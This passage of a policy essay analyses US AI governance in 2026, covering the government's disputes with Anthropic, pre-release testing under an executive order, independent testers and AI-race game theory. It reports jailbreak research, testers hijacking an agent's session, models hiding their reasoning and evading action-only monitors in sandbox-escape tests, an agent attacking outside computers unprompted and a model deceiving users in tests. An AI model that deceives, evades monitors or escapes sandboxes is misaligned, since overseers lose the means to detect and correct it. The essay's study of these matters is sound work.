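| Anthropic | refuse, publish its reasons and sue | keep its military business on its own terms | lost contracts and worried customers |
| Researchers | inform the judges and the public | inspect classified systems or decide how the military uses a model | a greater risk in criticising the government |

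### The licence order of 12 June

The second dispute began and ended much faster. According to Rasser, Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or get them to ignore their safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within about a day, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

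The letter did not mention closing the models to Americans, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone. In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and a billing address does not show a user's status. Suppose 300,000 of a developer's users are foreign persons, and its identity check catches 99% of them. The other 3,000 would still be using the model without a licence, and each could put the developer in breach of the order. A developer could build a better check, but that would take longer than an afternoon.

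Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Anthropic had lost 18 days of sales, or about 5% of a year's sales of the model, and may also have lost some customers who had learned that access could end overnight. American users lost access too, though the order was not meant for them. The administration had in effect banned two of the country's most capable models, despite having opposed AI regulation.

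The evidence isn't strong enough to call the order retaliation as part of the Pentagon's feud. Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", and Rasser allows that personal animosity may have played a part. But the warning came from Amazon, and White House officials had held friendly talks with Amodei in April about working together on Mythos. Rasser argues that the process would have been a failure even if the technical case was sound.

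### Is using a hosted model an export?

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers. When a lawyer in Paris asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, the request goes to a data centre, where the model writes the summary, and only the summary is sent back. If the data centre is in the United States, the weights never leave the country. An analysis in the Harvard Law Review, cited by Rasser, argues on this basis against treating access as an export.

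The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act and its deemed-export rules, which cover sharing controlled technology with a foreigner. A foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither its source code nor its weights. The answer might contain controlled technical information, and sending that abroad could be an export. That would justify requiring a licence for such answers, but not for summaries of contracts.

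The government's best argument is that export controls exist to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign adversaries, and a foreign army with a subscription gets much of a model's capability without holding the weights. If the law covers only the weights, a developer can keep them secure and still sell access to the model to anyone. That is a strong reason for Congress to regulate access, but a weaker reason to read access into the existing act, especially since the Commerce Department had long taken the opposite view. If the act doesn't cover access, a letter to one firm cannot make access an export.

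Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on 23 June on roughly this ground. Fable 5 returned a week later. Courts often decline to rule once a plaintiff has got back what it lost, so the question may stay open until the government issues another such order. The November rule on remote access did not settle the question, because the rule requires licences for chips and not for the use of models.

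### Who could check Amazon's warning

Officials needed to know whether the jailbreak worked, whether it gave an attacker much more help than other available models would, and whether Anthropic could block it quickly. The comparison with other models matters because outside testers regularly find ways around developers' safeguards. If a jailbreak works on every leading model, it makes more sense to improve them all than to switch off one.

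Amazon had the technical skill to answer these questions but was not independent, because it was Anthropic's competitor, supplier and investor. It probably did not invent the problem to harm a competitor, since its stake meant that a long shutdown would have cost it money too. Jassy may not have expected his warning to lead to a shutdown. Anthropic knew the models best but had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department asked its own testers at CAISI to confirm the finding before Lutnick wrote. Outside researchers could no longer test the claim once Anthropic had switched the models off.

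| Actor | Could | Could not | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | restrict two models with one letter | show the public that the danger was real | a lawsuit and doubts about its authority |
| Amazon | take its finding straight to a cabinet member | judge the danger as a neutral party | some risk to its own investment |
| Anthropic | withdraw the models and dispute the finding | tell foreign users from Americans at once | 18 days of sales |
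| Customers and outside researchers | sue or protest | use the models or repeat Amazon's test | interrupted work |

Courts helped establish the facts in the first dispute but were too slow for the second. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is very quick for a federal court, but her full examination of the Pentagon's evidence took until late August. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter the day it arrived and Lin had again ruled in 17 days, her order would have come on 29 June, a day before Fable 5 returned anyway.

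### The limits of two American cases

Both disputes involved the same company and administration and took place in the same few months. Some of what happened may reflect personal dislike between Amodei and a few officials, and two cases aren't enough to distinguish that from the ordinary relationship between a government and a developer. Anthropic was also in a strong position to refuse because it had a popular product, rich investors and lawyers who could fight in two courts at once. A smaller developer with one large military contract might have accepted the term quickly.

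The first case shows that the Pentagon can exclude a developer, at least for now. It did not test whether the Pentagon could also force an unwilling developer to supply or retrain a model, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The judges also did not decide whether Claude is fit to control weapons. Lin left that choice to the Pentagon, and the appeals court left it to the president and the defence secretary, who have the authority to make it but may lack the technical knowledge.

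The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only disputes that became public. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Those suppliers may have had no concerns, or they may have given way early in private negotiations that left no court record.

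## Independent research and testing

Private negotiations and most tests of unreleased models give outsiders little evidence to judge by. A developer knows the most about its own model because it can run versions the public never sees, switch off their safeguards and read the logs when something goes wrong. A government knows more about the threats, such as which foreign hackers are active and what software controls a power grid. Independent researchers have neither kind of knowledge, but they have less to lose if the results are bad.

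Suppose a new model can break into one type of industrial controller. The developer can measure how often the attack works. An intelligence agency may know that hundreds of substations use the controller, or that a hostile state has had the same attack for years, in which case the model adds little danger. An outside tester can repeat the developer's measurement and publish the result even if it embarrasses the developer and the agency.

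### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 provides for a classified benchmark that tests a model's advanced cyber abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, develops it with the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director sets a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".

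After that, the developer chooses whether to take part. It can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. The order sets no date for public release.

David Sacks secured the 30-day limit and voluntary testing while others were pushing to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

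The order also bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a promise not to require licences, and another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue because officials had ignored the bar.

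The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model's ability to help design a pathogen wouldn't count toward the threshold. Neither would deceiving its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

### How it has worked

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary procedure, but they were influencing releases before it existed. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues from this sequence that the programme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation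 for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion on the day of the limited launch.

OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree. In early June it had called for mandatory pre-release testing and independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. No one has pointed to a law that a refusal would have broken. That is an important difference from a licence, but it matters less if developers expect a refusal to bring a letter like the one Anthropic received. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access and constant consultation before major launches.

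The White House went through the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its terms, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

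That last preference makes sense for testing, because results from an early version may not apply to the finished product. But it means the government sees a model after the developer has probably been using it internally for some time. A month before launch is also late to discover a problem that requires retraining the model.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition had asked Trump to release it the day before, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain because its institute tests American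 models before release.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA. But neither risk is a reason to hide the rules about who has to take the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified but publishing a rough screen, based on compute or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. This would also partly address the complaint in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that secret rules may give the invited companies a head start over smaller ones.

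The choice of the NSA is harder to defend. It knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian agency, but it also carries them out, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the agency has used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It could therefore see a dangerous model as more useful than threatening. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray add that foreign developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

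The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides who has reached it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessment to research centres that the government already funds, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on the government for their income, so they would find it harder to contradict the Pentagon than a developer such as OpenAI.

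In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The audits are to be independent, but the accord isn't legally binding, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings can therefore change auditors or stop commissioning audits, though this would do some harm to its reputation.

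### Three testing bodies

CAISI, the testing body at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the most relevant experience of any civilian body but only a supporting role under the order. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now gives it a third name. Its counterparts include the UK AI Security Institute and METR, the non-profit that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

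| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | voluntary agreements with developers | voluntary agreements with developers | by each developer's invitation |
| Money | about $15 million in 2026 | almost six times as much | donations, with no fees from developers for evaluations |
| Staff | less than a third of the UK institute's | more than three times CAISI's | a few dozen in 2025 |
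| Publication | officials paused its reports on models in June | publishes many results | publishes, but may need a developer's consent to use confidential material |
| Power to stop a release | none | none | none |

The government figures come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, CAISI's $15 million budget would have lasted a little over three hours. It would pay 12 people for a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee. A House bill would raise the budget to $20 million, the most House appropriators allow, and write the center's duties into law.

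CAISI has good access to models for its size. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the new agreements, developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need such versions because when the ordinary version refuses to write an attack, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has a filter that a determined user might get around.

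NIST credits joint work by CAISI and the British institute for security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI says CAISI's testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with another technique, the testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

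The center has had much less influence over decisions. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but its findings had little effect. In April, the White House had removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. By November the center had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

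Officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the pause. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge, partly because CAISI examines Chinese models for risks.

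The halt wasn't complete. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But all three models named in NIST's list of the center's 2026 work are Chinese. Even if the tests were fair, a government's criticism of a rival's products is less persuasive when it doesn't publish its findings about domestic ones.

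A small calculation shows what the public loses. Suppose half of all new models have a serious flaw, and testers find 60% of the flaws and raise no false alarms. If they publish everything, a clean report lowers the probability of a flaw to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

and a bad report raises it to 100%. If they publish nothing, the public's estimate stays at 50%. Suppose instead that each developer decides whether to release its report, and hides the bad ones. Customers who know which models went through testing can then work out what a missing report means. If the list of tested models is also secret, they can't tell a hidden failure from a test that never took place. Publishing the list alone would therefore be worth something, even if the reports stayed classified.

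The British institute has no power to regulate either, but its findings are easier to trace. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also credited developers with progress. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for one model that worked across a range of dangerous biological questions, but more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later.

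The institute owes some of its influence to its closeness to the British government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It is independent of the developers but hardly of the government. METR is legally independent of both and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access.

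### Results that needed little compute

Researchers can learn a lot about a product without seeing how its maker built it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of light-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of dark-skinned women. The test needed about 1,300 well-chosen photographs and ordinary customer access. Brookings cites the study as a reason to give academics the means to audit the most important industry systems.

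Open-weight models allow more thorough tests. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for strings of odd characters that would make a model answer harmful requests. Their method required measuring how each change of a character affected the model's internal calculations, which is possible only with the weights, so they ran it on small open-weight models. The strings also worked on several companies' closed models, whose weights the researchers did not have. At best, the strings succeeded on 88% of the harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 54% of those to GPT-4, but only 2% of those to Claude 2.

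METR's best-known contribution is a way to measure progress. In March 2025 it published results for 170 tasks, mostly in software, on which it had timed skilled people. It fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. With β = 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about one hour to four and a half.

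This work takes a lot of paid human time, and it takes more as models improve. If horizons double every seven months, the tasks needed to measure them become about 3.3 times as long each year. Timing three people at $100 an hour on each of 100 two-hour tasks costs $60,000, while using 40-hour tasks costs $1.2 million. Frontier models now often finish work that would take a person a day or more, so a test designed in 2025 can't measure them precisely. Software tasks with clear scoring are also tidier than most real jobs, so a long horizon on them doesn't show that a model could replace an engineer.

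Outside researchers also invent methods that the developers adopt. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which cuts the time a chip spends moving data to and from its memory. In their test it trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, about three times as fast as one common implementation. FlashAttention raises u in the training-time formula given earlier, the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves. Even a 10% gain in u gives a developer with 100,000 chips as much extra computing power as 10,000 more chips would, and no university owns that many.

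### Models built in public

Most companies that publish a model's weights keep its training data secret, but a few public-interest projects release nearly everything. Ai2, a Seattle non-profit founded by Paul Allen of Microsoft, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its training text includes more than 1,000 languages, and the developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away.

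These projects are far from the frontier in compute. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

or roughly one-eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Fully open models such as OLMo are valuable mainly because they let people outside the developer answer questions about them. When OLMo produces a surprising sentence, a researcher can search its training data for the same words to find out whether the model copied them. Someone who suspects that certain documents caused an unwanted behavior can remove them and repeat part of the training. Only OpenAI's staff could do either with GPT-6 Astra. But very large models may behave differently from small ones, so a finding about OLMo is only a hypothesis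 about a frontier model until someone with access to that model checks it.

### Access, funding and models that are harder to read

METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. The arrangement gave METR facts it couldn't have got otherwise, but it also gave OpenAI a chance to influence the assessment of its own model. Even without an approval requirement, a tester that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

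Funding creates a similar problem. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million for open models, about half of it from Nvidia, which benefits when more people train models. The MIT project behind the Brookings study of industry's growing influence has received grants from Microsoft and IBM. The study still criticised industry, so such funding doesn't always prevent criticism. Funding can also influence which subjects researchers choose, which is harder to detect because nobody sees the studies they never proposed.

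Models are becoming harder to monitor, a newer problem that better access would not solve. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of deception or cheating. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. When the institute told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

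The models were following instructions, so this is evidence of their abilities rather than of what they would choose to do. It still weakens outside testing, because reading a model's reasoning takes few resources and doesn't require access to its weights. Examining the calculations inside a model might partly make up for the loss, but this requires the weights, which developers are much less willing to share. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

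### What to publish and what to hold back

Published research is a public good in the economist's sense, because one person's use of a result leaves just as much for everyone else, and the researcher can't limit who uses it. Chinese developers, for example, can use FlashAttention as freely as American ones. Keeping the method secret would have slowed Chinese developers a little, but it would also have denied it to every university, and a large company might have found it anyway.

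The balance is different for an attack that works today. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, which protects users without letting the company keep the finding secret. A fixed delay would suit many jailbreaks too, though developers can't always fix a weakness in a neural network as neatly as a line of code.

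Test scores are safer to release than test questions. Reporting that a model completed 60% of a set of cyber tasks helps customers and legislators, and gives an attacker little that they couldn't learn from an afternoon with the model. A developer could use the tasks themselves to learn how to pass, and a criminal could use them to learn what to try. That is a good reason to classify a benchmark, but not to stop CAISI's reports. Publishing a list of weaknesses in GLM-5.3 also helps Z.ai fix them, a drawback officials evidently accepted when the model was Chinese.

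Open weights carry the largest risk because nobody can take them back. How much they help a rival depends on what the rival already has. A Chinese developer with a model as good as GLM-5.3 would learn little from Apertus, but it would learn a great deal from the weights of Mythos, and so would a criminal group that could never have trained a model. Pre-release testing therefore matters most for powerful open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out.

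## What changes when AI is treated as a national security matter

National security framing presents a technology as a matter of national survival or military advantage. It affects who may examine an AI model, what they may publish and which laws the government can use. When the Trump administration chose the NSA to lead its tests of frontier models, it treated their ability to carry out cyberattacks as a military concern. A civilian agency could have run the same tests and handled what it found as a product defect.

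### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, *Security*. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises their view that security is a status people give to an issue, not an objective condition.

The process has three steps. A speaker with some authority declares that something threatens the survival of a nation, a government or a way of life. An audience, such as voters or a legislature, accepts the claim. The government can then take measures that normal politics would not allow. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that abstract threats are easier to securitise, because people have no direct experience that contradicts them. The theory does not establish whether a threat is real, since politicians can securitise an imaginary danger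 or ignore a real one.

Many public statements about AI since 2024 are examples of the first step. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the first two below. The next two come from *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), and the last two from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

| Date | Speaker | Threat or prize | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
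| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | authoritarian states could lead in AI | democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" |
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress | a rival could build human-level AI first | Congress funds a "Manhattan Project-like program" |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | authoritarian regimes use stolen AI for war and spying | governments avoid "excessive regulation" |
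| March 2025 | OpenAI | a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | fewer obstacles for American developers |
| August 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | rivals could catch up | the government acts to "slow geopolitical rivals" |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | the United States keeps its lead |

The second step has been only partly successful. Congress has not created the programme its commission proposed. In his order launching the Genesis Mission, Trump compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission trains no frontier models. Visa limits on Chinese AI researchers, which *High vs. Low AGI* counts as successful securitisation, went further. The president already had the power to impose them, so fewer people had to agree.

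Ordinary AI regulation still uses calmer language. Guo and Zhang measured which words occur close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the words most strongly associated with "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", both engineering terms. The sample includes Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has revoked, so newer documents may use different language.

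Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He points out that people use Nvidia's chips for video games, medical imaging and logistics, and says he recommends them to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", The Cairo Review reports. Scholars partly agree. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they accept that it could include a military arms race.

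Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but his argument is reasonable for chips as a class. It is weaker for particular models such as Mythos, which its own developer, Anthropic, kept from the general public because of what it could do in a cyberattack. Civilian uses also don't exempt a technology from control, since governments monitor uranium enrichment even when the fuel is for power stations.

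### What the actors gain and lose

Treating AI as a national security matter helps governments get money, as in the 2027 budget request, which favours defence over science. It also helps them justify secrecy, such as the NSA's classified benchmark, and makes judges more likely to defer to them, as the appeals court did in its ruling on Anthropic. But secrecy excludes people who might have caught a mistake. Outsiders still can't tell whether the danger behind the June order against Anthropic's models was real.

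The national security framing can also weaken a government's control over firms. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it didn't become law. In June 2026 the Trump administration used security arguments first to disclaim mandatory licences and then to impose one on Anthropic.

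Abiri argues that giving up safeguards for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a great deal, and the extra speed adds more to security than the lost safeguards did. He rejects all three assumptions. As evidence that leads don't last, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy for everyone. Still, he is right that a government makes a bad trade when it permanently drops a safeguard for a lead of a few months.

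Firms gain contracts and help with chips, power and permits, but in return they lose some control over who uses their models and when they are released. The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will become more like arms manufacturers, which are privately owned but hold security clearances and serve the government first in a crisis. Unlike arms manufacturers, which sell mostly to governments, frontier developers have customers all over the world. Each time Washington restricts access to an American model, foreign customers have more reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

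Developers have helped make the case against their own independence. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic conceded the central premise of state control when it withheld Mythos. An executive who compares a product to a weapon will struggle to explain why a private company should decide who gets it. Some legislators agree, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

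Researchers can gain defence funding and still publish openly, as long as officials choose not to classify their work. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the early AI work at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and most of it was openly published. Under a 1985 presidential directive, which later administrations reaffirmed, federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible unless the government classifies it.

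Researchers may lose foreign colleagues even when the work stays open. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A project that admits only citizens excludes most new computer science PhDs and may drive some of them to a rival. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

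### The case for the framing

The best reason to treat frontier AI as a security matter is that it already helps people break into computers. Anthropic says that Mythos outperforms humans at some cybersecurity tasks, and released it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the NSA's behaviour makes it more credible. The agency reportedly had Anthropic's engineers working inside it on cyber operations against China, even though the Pentagon had excluded the company. It would have little reason to do this if the technology weren't especially useful. The Hugging Face incident also showed that agents can attack outside computers without being told to.

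*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, private firms may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A state that steals the weights gets the model without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it cost to develop.

Security agencies also have practised ways of passing on urgent warnings. The US government set up a system called CRITIC in 1959, and in its first year the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Amazon's warning about Fable 5, by contrast, went from the company's chief executive to the Treasury secretary. A formal channel could have delivered the warning to people able to verify it.

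Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 for staying ahead, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety work. A country six months ahead can delay a model by four months and still be first, while a country level with its rival loses first place if it waits at all. A lead reduces the risk only if whoever has it is willing to give some of it up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration wants dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control.

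The Cairo Review points out that Anthropic's public arguments tend to merge the claim that dangerous models need strong safeguards with the claim that the United States must keep a decisive advantage over China. The evidence from 2026 supports the first claim well and justifies guarding model weights, limiting access and testing before release. It supports the second much less, because a model that finds flaws in software also helps to repair them, and nobody has shown that a few months' lead in this skill would let one country dominate another.

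### Whether the rhetoric creates the race

Critics think the framing could produce the race it describes. If American officials believe China is racing, they relax rules and build faster. Chinese officials then have a reason to speed up, and the Americans can point to this as proof they were right.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studied the narrative that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it for lasting dominance. He concluded that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China's public statements and conduct don't clearly fit such a race, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which a country in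 a race for survival would be unlikely to do. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public does and profit from policies that favour speed.

This evidence is limited because public conduct reveals little about a secret programme, and the paper itself cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. A company can also believe in a threat and profit from it, so a commercial motive doesn't make the claim false. China plainly competes in AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only the much narrower claim about superintelligence and permanent dominance. The distinction matters for policy because a government can support its industry and restrict chip exports without starting a crash programme to build superintelligence.

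### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would be a mistake even if its advocates are right about the technology. They start from two of the advocates' premises. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give a decisive military advantage to the first country that built it. That advantage depends on a sudden jump in ability, since other countries could keep up with gradual progress, and on AI that can defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival.

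They derive three dangers from these premises. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the rival project before it succeeds. A sudden jump in AI's abilities leaves little time to develop ways to control it. And the few people in charge of a system that can defeat foreign armies could also use it to overthrow their own democracy.

The first danger, war, would be small only if the rival were unaware of the project's importance, deceived about its progress or confident of winning. But an unaware rival isn't racing, so there is no need to race it. Deceiving a rival would mean hiding enormous data centres and their power use. A confident rival must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. Better security against spies could stop the rival from keeping up by stealing results, but that would give it more reason to attack.

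Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma. Each country's first choice is for both to hold back, but each would race if it expected the other to. The table shows one country's payoffs, using Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman swap the 0 and the 2, apparently by mistake. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, holding back is the best choice in their version whatever the rival does, which contradicts their text.

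Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. It expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better if

10q > q + 1, or q > 1/9

so it needs only 11% confidence in its rival. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect inspections could be enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which was set at 2. One way to estimate this value, b, is V(1 − w)(1 − l)(1 − d), where V is the value of a victory in which nothing goes wrong, and w, l and d are the probabilities of war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. Each of these three outcomes is valued at 0. The country needs confidence of at least 1/(11 − b), and no amount of confidence is enough once b reaches 10.

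| Value of a clean victory (V) | Probability of each danger | Value of racing alone (b) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 5.1 | 17% |
| 10 | 5% | 8.6 | 41% |
| 12 | 5% | 10.3 | none is enough |
| 20 | 20% | 10.2 | none is enough |

A government that cares only about survival has no reason to value victory above mutual restraint, so its V is about 10 and Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds. A government that also wants dominance has a higher V and may find racing rational despite large dangers. Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" describes more than survival. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends as much on the premise about what governments want as on the premise about technology.

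The danger of war may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China or the United States would be unlikely to attack a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, especially while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. It accepts that they might if an AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The danger of losing control of AI doesn't depend on the likelihood of war, so Katzke and Futerman's argument still holds in a weaker form.

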